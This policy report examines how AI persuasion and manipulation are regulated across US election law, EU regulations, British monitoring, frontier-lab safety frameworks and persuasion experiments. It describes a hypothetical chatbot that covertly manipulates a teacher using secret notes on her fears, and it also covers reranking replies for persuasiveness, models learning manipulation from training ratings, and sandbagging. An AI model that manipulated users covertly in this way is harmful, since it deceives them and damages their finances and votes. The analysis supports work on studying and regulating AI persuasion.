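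*FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of which are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026. A Senate committee approved them on party lines only in early December, and the full Senate was due to vote on 7 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Their confirmation would restore the quorum, though the FEC has often deadlocked along party lines even with one.

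A quorum at the Federal Election Commission matters less for AI deception than for questions about money, such as who paid for a chatbot and whether a foreigner supplied the funds. The commissioners had a quorum in 2024 when they chose not to write a regulation on AI and instead to apply the existing ban, which covers only certain kinds of impersonation, case by case. In *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, the reform group Issue One also wants Congress to change the rules, starting by requiring political advertisers to disclose their donors before election day and treating digital and television advertisements equally.

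### State laws on deepfakes

State legislators have done more than Congress. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with laws on political deepfakes. Most allow a deepfake if it carries a disclaimer. California's AB 2355, as quoted in WashU Law's *Political Media*, requires the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Colorado also requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the deepfake and when. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer.

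Many of these laws apply only near an election, most often in the last 90 days, and in Texas only in the last 30. The law firm Wiley explains in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that in most states the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue the sponsor to have it taken down. In California anyone can sue, whereas in Maryland only the state can. Penalties range from small fines to prison. Most of the laws exempt satire and news reporting. Courts have blocked laws in California and Hawaii on free-speech grounds.

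Legislators wrote these laws to address false depictions of real people, such as the videos, described in the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026), that put the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a three-way romance with two Democratic congresswomen. A viewer can compare such a video with what actually happened. The teacher's chatbot depicts no one and only writes text about banks and a candidate's voting record. A state deepfake law would clearly apply only if the chatbot spoke in a candidate's cloned voice or showed a candidate's face. This restriction makes sense because a law against misleading political argument in general would apply to a great deal of ordinary campaigning.

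### Three European laws

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, is broader than any of the American laws. It covers messages by or for political actors, and messages from anyone else that are liable and designed to influence an election, a referendum or the making of legislation. It applies to both paid advertisements and the sponsor's own in-house work. Each message must carry a label that identifies it as political advertising and names the sponsor. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for advertisements about it.

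The rules on targeting come close to prohibiting what the imaginary chatbot does. An online advertiser may use personal data to choose who sees a political message only if the person concerned provided the data and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The rules also forbid profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions. The teacher gave the chatbot her data, but she never agreed to this use of it, and the chatbot's notes on her beliefs would be sensitive data.

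The regulation might even apply to the coin dealer who stops selling coins and argues that gold should be tax-free, which consumer law largely doesn't cover. It is unclear whether a private conversation counts as an advertisement. The regulation covers dissemination "by any means", but it was written with posters, broadcasts and online advertisements in mind, and it doesn't explain where in a three-hour conversation the label should go. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending political advertising on their services in the EU, but that doesn't stop a campaign from running its own chatbot.

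Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections. The European Commission can fine those that don't up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In its March 2024 guidelines, the Commission asks them to label deepfakes and to base AI-generated answers about voting on official information as far as possible. The Act also covers chatbots built into these services. In May 2024, for instance, the Commission demanded internal documents from Microsoft about the risks of Copilot, because Copilot was part of the Bing search engine.

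A standalone chatbot is a harder case because the act regulates intermediaries, which carry other people's content or help users find it, whereas a chatbot composes its own. However, the act's definition of a search engine allows results "in any format". OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission began considering whether to designate it. A designation that covered only search would leave open whether the act applies when the model answers a political question without searching. The campaign's own chatbot, with perhaps 10,000 users, would be far too small to be designated.

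The AI Act comes closest to explicitly covering the teacher's chatbot. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The list excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning canvassing routes. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical documentation, design it so that people can oversee it, and register it in an EU database. A campaign that adapts a general assistant to persuade voters can become the provider itself and take on these duties.

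Because the class is defined by what a system is intended to do, an ordinary assistant that a million people ask for voting advice does not fall into it merely because its answers affect votes. The duties concern how a provider builds and documents a system, so a campaign could in principle comply and still persuade people very effectively. None of the duties applies yet, and the EU has postponed their start date from August 2026 to December 2027, several months after France is due to elect its next president.

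### The British warning system

Britain's Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign spending and advertising, is trying to warn people about deepfakes quickly instead of punishing those who make them. In a pilot during the local elections of May 2026, an AI system analysed about three million social-media posts and flagged 147 items. Staff reviewed these and referred ten seriously misleading ones to social-media companies or the police. The chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, told a panel that the posts had little effect.

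The commission now wants to tell candidates and parties about significant deepfakes within three hours, roughly the time Rangarajan thinks a post needs to go viral. The system is "perpetrator neutral", meaning that the commission warns the candidate without waiting to learn whether a foreign agency or a teenager made the deepfake. Finding the culprit can take weeks or months, so this avoids the delay that attribution causes in cybersecurity and military responses. Rangarajan also wants the commission to concentrate on claims that could disrupt the election itself, such as a false report that a candidate has withdrawn, which keeps it out of most political arguments.

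The system works on posts that its software can collect, so it would miss private conversations. According to Ball, Rangarajan said the commission had to apply laws from 1983 and 2000, and that it wasn't obvious that an election regulator should be monitoring social media on a large scale. He also said the commission had detected signs that the algorithm of a platform, which he did not name, favoured one political viewpoint during a campaign. He said British law had no remedy for this.

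### What happened in the 2026 midterms

American voters used chatbots in the November 2026 midterms, but estimates of how many differ widely. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. The second figure may include people who looked up earlier elections or read AI summaries in search engines.

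Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on election day about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, and more than 5% were specifically about elections or voting. Users mostly asked how to register or where candidates stood, but in less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles psychotherapist who used ChatGPT to help him choose candidates for mayor and other offices. Persuasion may matter most in less prominent contests, where people often have no firm opinion and few other sources of information.

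Several groups tested whether the answers were right. For the largest test, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to enter common Google searches about 63 close races, word for word, into seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October the researchers had collected 151,872 answers.

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of AI answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated on some fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. The error rate on these questions was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. When the researchers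 asked in Spanish, 32% of attempts produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

These are interim figures. The nonprofit planned to publish its full methodology and the remaining data in November.

Other tests gave quite different error rates:

- States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in January and February, down from 7–8% the previous autumn. But ChatGPT listed the candidates for governor incompletely 88.9% of the time, and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers.
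- An audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, which Bode and Groome summarise, found that most answers about when, where and how to vote, and who was eligible, were accurate 92–95% of the time. Accuracy was lower in Spanish.
- Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, describe a *Washington Post* test of six chatbots with addresses in every US county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% did not name the voter's congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one.
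- A study by Forum AI, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections.

The researchers asked about different things. A registration deadline is the same for a whole state and easy to look up, whereas a voter guide has to match an address with the right district and every candidate in it. The *Post* also traced some mistakes to websites that themselves appeared to be AI-generated. After it contacted the companies, Amazon paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides, and OpenAI appeared to change ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI and Anthropic cited partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information, while Microsoft said it was looking into the *Post*'s results.

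No election regulator clearly had the job of correcting these errors. A chatbot that gives the wrong date isn't impersonating a candidate or showing a deepfake, and laws against lying about when to vote generally apply only to people who do it knowingly. State election officials are responsible for accurate information, but a researcher quoted by Bode and Groome found a large communication gap between them and the AI companies. In practice, journalists and nonprofits found the mistakes, and the companies decided what to do about them.

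All these tests measured accuracy, not persuasion. A campaign's chatbot could give the teacher the right date, polling place and list of candidates, and then spend an hour frightening her into voting for one of them.

### What election officials can count

Spending is the easiest thing to measure because campaigns have to report it. It was a fair guide to a campaign's reach when most persuasion meant buying airtime. But a campaign that rents a chatbot might report one payment to a software company, which would not show how many people used the chatbot or what it told them. If conversations are cheap, a large effort could appear in the report as a minor expense.

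Officials can also check that advertisements carry labels, which are valuable because they show voters who is speaking. But a regulator that finds a label on every advertisement still doesn't know whether the advertisements misled anyone. Reach is more informative, and public archives of political advertisements often estimate how many people saw each one. A similar archive for chatbots would need to include at least the number of conversations and the operator's hidden instructions. Publishing the conversations would expose what people like the teacher had confided.

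Votes are the outcome people care about most, and officials count them precisely, but the count doesn't show why people voted as they did. Suppose a candidate wins by 600 votes after 10,000 people have talked to the campaign's chatbot. If the chatbot moved 301 of them, about 3%, from the other candidate, it decided the race, because each switch changes the margin by two votes. An ordinary opinion poll could not detect an effect that small, and the secret ballot prevents anyone from checking how each person voted.

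### A candidate, a ballot and a date

Most election rules apply only once there is something to vote on. Suppose the foreign state's chatbot spends two years persuading the teacher that her country's alliance is a waste of money, without mentioning a candidate or an election. The FEC would have little reason to look at it, and no state's 90-day period would have begun. A candidate who opposes the alliance could later run an honest, correctly labelled advertisement that reminds her of what she already believes.

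Many rules tied to the election date also lapse once voting ends, even though a chatbot that convinces people the count was fraudulent can do much of its damage in the following weeks.

Legislators could extend the period the rules cover or drop the requirement that a candidate be involved, as the EU has partly done by including attempts to influence legislation. But almost any conversation about taxes, wars or schools might eventually affect a vote. If a legislature removed all the limits, an election regulator would supervise political discussion in general, using powers designed for a contest that ends on a known day.

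## The case for regulating the model's ability to manipulate

A regulator of AI models can act before anyone uses a model to influence an election or a sale, because the model's ability to change minds exists before any customer has access to it. Google DeepMind takes this approach in its safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does the same by including "harmful manipulation" among the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess.

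### Testing before there is an operator

Suppose the developer of the model behind the teacher's chatbot finds before release that the model can talk a large share of volunteers out of a sensible financial decision. The developer could train it to refuse covert persuasion, watch for customers who ask for it, restrict access to customers it has identified, or delay the release. Any of these measures might protect the teacher without anyone first having to find out whether a foreign state or a coin dealer was running the chatbot.

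Supervision is also easier at this stage because thousands of operators may build persuasive chatbots, but only a few companies can train the most capable models. Those companies already test models for the ability to help make biological weapons, without waiting for a customer to attempt it. People who favour model regulation want developers to treat manipulation the same way.

Regulating the model's ability to manipulate could also cover persuasion that nobody intended, as when Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient. An agency would have had no sponsor, seller or candidate to pursue, but a tester could still have measured how extended conversations with the model affected people's beliefs.

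### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI was an early adopter of this idea. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four tracked risks, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It graded a model by the kind of human persuasion the model could reproduce at almost no cost:

| Level | What the model can match or do | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
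|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would be like hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

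OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored high or lower. The company called its thresholds speculative, and the gap between medium and high was very wide. A model that wrote a million competent op-eds a day could have been rated medium, and the framework did not explain how a tester would recognise a model as effective as a "country-wide change agent".

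In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*. The second version (OpenAI, 2025) tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria: there is a plausible path to severe harm, the ability can be measured, the harm would be severe, people could not already cause it without advanced AI, and it would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

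OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without specifying which ones it failed. Severity and immediacy are the likeliest, because opinions usually change slowly and opponents can answer back. The company also argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as technical standards for recording where a piece of content came from. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it assigned persuasion to three other places:

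- The Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave, which prohibits manipulating political views.
- Its usage policies, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying with its products.
- Its investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

These measures can do some good, but only the Model Spec applies before an operator appears, and it sets no capability level that would block a release. Investigators normally start after someone has begun misusing a product. In one case, OpenAI found scammers who approached male American medical workers in their forties by replying to their social-media posts about golf.

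Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs", and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also found the company's reasons unconvincing. An anonymous safety researcher defended the decision to Fortune, arguing that persuasion is difficult to test before release and that terms of service can deal with malicious uses.

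OpenAI's decision follows from its definition of severe harm, but that definition largely determines the outcome. A manipulated election could be very serious and still not qualify, because it has no death toll and no obvious financial cost. The framework also has "research categories" for abilities that do not meet the criteria but need further study, such as deliberately underperforming in tests. If the main obstacle was immature science, OpenAI could have put persuasion there.

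OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity shows how much more attention a tracked ability gets. In August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to this evidence and to a separate security incident. The response included a two-week pause in some training and new monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools. The framework would not require anything similar for any finding about persuasion.

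OpenAI's revisions in 2026 have not restored the old levels. The August announcement promised changes to the framework but did not mention persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, still applied the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, has sections on containing models, testing their alignment and preventing misuse, but none on persuasion. OpenAI did include the risk again in May 2026, in a separate document it wrote to satisfy regulators.

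### Google's threshold and Anthropic's omission

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April, calls this threshold a "critical capability level", meaning a level at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches this level if, over the course of interactions with it, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if the change is reasonably likely to add to expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

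Google also sets an earlier "alert threshold" for each critical level. When a model passes it, staff assess how close the model is to the critical level and prepare a response. If the model reaches the critical level, Google must develop safeguards, such as safety training, account monitoring and user verification, and test whether people can get around them. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept it before Google releases the model to outsiders.

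Crossing Google's manipulation threshold does not automatically stop a release, and Google does not require the safeguards for internal use or further development. It also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals. It does not recommend stronger security, reasoning that manipulation would cause harm relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. It calls the whole threshold "exploratory".

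Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for manipulation. The version in force since 8 July 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Manipulation comes up only indirectly, for example where Anthropic recommends that developers gather evidence that their models don't tend to manipulate users. The company wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and to deal with other legal requirements in separate documents.

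One of those documents is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. It covers harmful manipulation, along with cyberattacks, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control (Anthropic, 2026). The company also studies election integrity outside its voluntary thresholds. Anthropic thus assesses, for regulators, its models' ability to manipulate, but its own policy sets no level at which that ability would call for stronger protections.

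### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems and separately requires developers of the most capable models to manage risks. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025. An authority enforcing its main provision on manipulation has to establish four things.

Somebody must have marketed, supplied or used an AI system. This covers the company that offers a chatbot and the operator who rents it, and it can cover an operator abroad if people in the EU receive the output. It does not cover a model that nobody has yet built into a system. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a foreign state might try to claim this exemption for its chatbot.

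The system must also use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. In guidelines issued in February 2025, the Commission said that a provider doesn't have to intend the manipulation. A system may learn to manipulate because doing so earned it good ratings in training. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives people accurate information and leaves them free to judge it, even if it appeals to their emotions. The teacher's chatbot hides its aim and keeps secret notes on her fears, so it probably wouldn't count as lawful persuasion, whoever was operating it.

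The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. This test closely resembles the one in EU consumer law, but it isn't limited to commercial decisions, so the ban could cover a vote. But if the teacher only comes to think less of an alliance, there may be no decision to examine.

Finally, the distortion must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to cause it, to the person or to others. The Act's preamble refers in particular to harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests, including harm that accumulates over time. The fraudster's chatbot would easily meet this condition, but it is much harder to show that the campaign's chatbot does, because an authority would have to argue that a vote won by manipulation is itself a significant harm.

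A companion provision bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique. The teacher might qualify because of her age. Her lost savings are less certain to count as a specific economic situation, since the preamble's example is extreme poverty.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively. Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

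Who enforces the ban depends on how a company built and distributed the system. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the EU's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into the very large platforms and search engines covered by the Digital Services Act. National authorities handle most others. If the teacher lived in the EU and used a model developer's own assistant, her case would go to the AI Office. The four operators rented their chatbot from a company that may have built it on another developer's model. If so, a national authority would be responsible.

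Choosing national authorities brings back the older categories. In 2025, for example, the French government proposed splitting enforcement of the manipulation bans between its consumer-protection directorate and Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms. The European Commission acknowledged in August that enforcement would depend on member states designating suitable authorities and giving them enough resources.

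Since the same month, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are AI, but the rule does not require the teacher's chatbot to reveal who is paying for it. The AI Office has an online tool for complaints about systems it supervises, but the teacher would need to suspect manipulation before using it.

### The code of practice

The Act's duties for models come closer to testing an ability in advance. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose effects could spread widely through society. The *Code of Practice* (2025) describes how a developer can fulfil these duties. Signing it is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the AI Office by other adequate means that it does.

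The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting human behaviour or beliefs by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or important decision-makers. The drafters were particularly concerned about long exchanges in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence. This describes the teacher's conversations well, but they would meet the definition only if the chatbot targeted many people like her.

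CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each, they analyse how likely and how severe the harm would be and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the process. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories then base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether they have found its risks acceptable. They must also send the AI Office a report on the model and later report any serious incidents.

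The company still does most of the judging, but since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to check its work. The office can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The duties don't yet cover every model in use, because developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

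These powers apply once a sufficiently capable model is on the European market, whether or not a sponsor, a sale or a candidate is involved. Companies generally sell the same models in many countries, so safeguards that the AI Office demands could also benefit American users.

### Signing the code after dropping the risk

OpenAI signed the code after removing persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, so it has to assess a risk it had decided not to track. It responded by publishing a separate document in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the new document applied that approach to specific legal duties.

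OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI. The manipulation category comes from the EU code, since the Californian law defines catastrophic risk mainly by mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of incident. OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It says its approach to manipulation is "exploratory" and in the early stages of development, and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

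OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk partly by reviewing the tiers for each category, but it has no tiers for manipulation. The code's four listed risks each need measurable tiers, and other criteria are allowed only for risks that are not on the list. OpenAI's document is hard to reconcile with that requirement. It also describes manipulation risk mainly in terms of influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which fits the foreign state's chatbot better than the coin dealer's.

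OpenAI can reply that a tier created before anyone knows how to measure manipulation would give false reassurance. This is a serious argument, and Google's caution about its own threshold supports it. But it weakens the case for regulating the model. That approach was very attractive because a developer could act before any operator appeared. A developer that has to wait and watch what its customers do is in much the same position as the investigators who look for influence operations.

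Without the code, OpenAI could have left manipulation to its usage policies and misuse team indefinitely. Now it has to give the AI Office an account of the risk, and the office can ask why that account has no tiers and run its own tests. The result will depend on whether officials press OpenAI for answers and whether anyone can design a test worth requiring.

### What a threshold would have to measure

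Testing a model's ability to persuade is harder than testing its knowledge of biology. An expert can check a laboratory protocol without releasing a pathogen, but a persuasion test needs people whose minds might change. It also needs a baseline. In 2023 OpenAI compared its models with human persuaders, while Google compares the expected harm with what would happen without generative AI. The choice of baseline matters because a model that is as convincing as an ordinary canvasser offers no advantage in a single conversation, but it can talk to a million people on the same evening.

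The test would also have to resemble real manipulation. Volunteers in a study usually spend a short time with a chatbot they know they are evaluating, whereas the teacher might confide in hers for months. Researchers cannot ethically try to talk volunteers out of their savings, so they have to use small sums or imaginary decisions. The researchers would also need to follow up weeks later to see whether any change had lasted. Google's framework does not give a score at which a model reaches its threshold.

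Measuring whether people changed their minds, even perfectly, would not show whether the model persuaded them fairly. Counting manipulative tactics cannot replace measuring their effect, because Akbulut and colleagues found only a weak link between the two. A developer might therefore need two tests, one for how the model argues and one for the effect of its arguments, and would still have to decide how to combine them.

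Google's threshold also depends on harm "at severe scale", so testers have to guess before release how large an audience operators will reach.

### What could escape the threshold

Lawful persuasion is the most awkward case because it uses the same ability as manipulation. A developer can refuse most detailed requests about making a pathogen with little effect on ordinary users, but people often ask chatbots for help with persuasive writing, such as job applications, sermons and fundraising letters. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer has to distinguish between uses, which again means checking the operator, the audience and the purpose. An operator who asks for an honest-sounding appeal and conceals how it will be used could pass most of those checks.

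Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and train it further on successful sales calls or political conversations. The original developer's test would then no longer describe the model in use. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Making a model more persuasive could take far less. The ban on manipulation would still apply if the operator's chatbot is aimed at people in the EU, but an authority would have to find the operator before enforcing it.

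Open models could also weaken the safeguards on closed ones. When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it considers whether similarly capable models are already available with fewer protections, since its release would then add little risk. OpenAI has a comparable provision for its tracked risks, but its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for the rest.

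Small effects spread across many users may be the hardest to catch. Google's threshold requires a model to change beliefs "substantially", and the company treats manipulation as a risk of misuse by outsiders. Suppose instead that a popular assistant has a slight, unintended tilt on some political question, and that talking to it moves one user in 200 from one side to the other. If 20 million people discussed the question with it, 100,000 would change sides. On an evenly divided question, a simple experiment comparing users with non-users would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, though measuring everyone's opinion beforehand would reduce the number. Few developers would run a study that large before a release.

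## What experiments show about how well AI persuades

Any test of a model's ability to manipulate people depends on some view of what makes AI persuasion dangerous. Researchers and officials mostly point to the model's skill, its false claims, its use of personal data or the number of people it can reach.

Each answer favours a different category. If the danger is skill, developers and the AI Office are well placed to deal with it because they can test a model before release. If it is false claims, consumer agencies have long experience proving that statements mislead. If it is personal data, the case would be stronger for the data-security measures that Robert Green wants the Pentagon to support and for the EU's limits on targeted political messages. If it is reach, the case would be stronger for relying on the cybersecurity teams that remove networks of accounts and the election regulators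 that track campaign spending.

### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these explanations on 76,977 British adults. The study appeared in *Science*, and some of its researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, and then rated it again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a fixed position on one of 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Because participants were randomly assigned to the groups, the difference between the groups' final ratings measures the conversation's effect.

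In an average version of the test, the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points, enough to take someone from mildly opposed to mildly in favour. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

### Skill, or speed

Larger models were more persuasive, but size was not the main factor. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of presumably equal size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds.

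Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would do most to change a person's mind, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The technique is awkward for regulators because the original developer's test would understate how persuasive the finished chatbot could be, even though the model writing the replies is unchanged.

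Until recently, it was unclear whether AI persuades better than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies and found insufficient evidence of an overall difference. But the average may hide improvement as models become more capable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises experiments on nine controversial topics in which more capable models persuaded people better, while weaker ones often hardened the opinions they were meant to change.

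*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders. Newer models and several kinds of people tried to change participants' opinions on ten British policies in live text chats. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

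Much of this advantage came from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against it. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

The contest's conditions suited the AI because the debaters could not paste in prepared text and everyone was arguing with strangers. A doctor or an old friend might be more persuasive, and the same debaters might do better in person. But the conditions are fairly close to how the teacher uses the chatbot, since she also types to it and reads long answers.

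*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared chatbots with human advocates in videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots were more persuasive, but they also had more time, which may explain some of the difference. In the first experiment, the chatbots agreed to carry out the persuasion task in every conversation. The developers' safeguards therefore did not block ordinary political advocacy, as one would expect if the developers permit lawful persuasion.

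### False claims

Models that made more claims also tended to make more false ones. In the *Science* study, fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30% of claims inaccurate.

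Another test suggests that false claims don't themselves make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies were not more compelling than the truth. A model pushed to supply many facts seems to run out of accurate ones and start making false claims.

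People are poor at telling false claims from true ones. In the contest with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of false claims participants heard and how much they thought the other side had made things up. People also felt just as well informed after hearing false claims as after hearing true ones.

Facts also mattered in the main study of voters, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The researchers had chatbots argue for leading candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and assigned people to the conversations at random, according to AIhub. About 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved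 likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, the effect on opposing voters was around 10 points. The researchers measured these effects straight after the conversation.

The *Nature* study also found that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told all the chatbots to be truthful. In their commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai warn that AI can spread inaccuracies unevenly because of the information models have learned. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas the teacher does not know this.

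A consumer agency could therefore stop a chatbot from lying about gold without making it much less persuasive. Rand told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

### Manipulative tactics

AI can also persuade people unfairly without making false claims. Google DeepMind's study by Akbulut and colleagues measured separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. The study included nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, investments and food supplements. A third of the participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal. For half of those who talked with it, the model also had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics.

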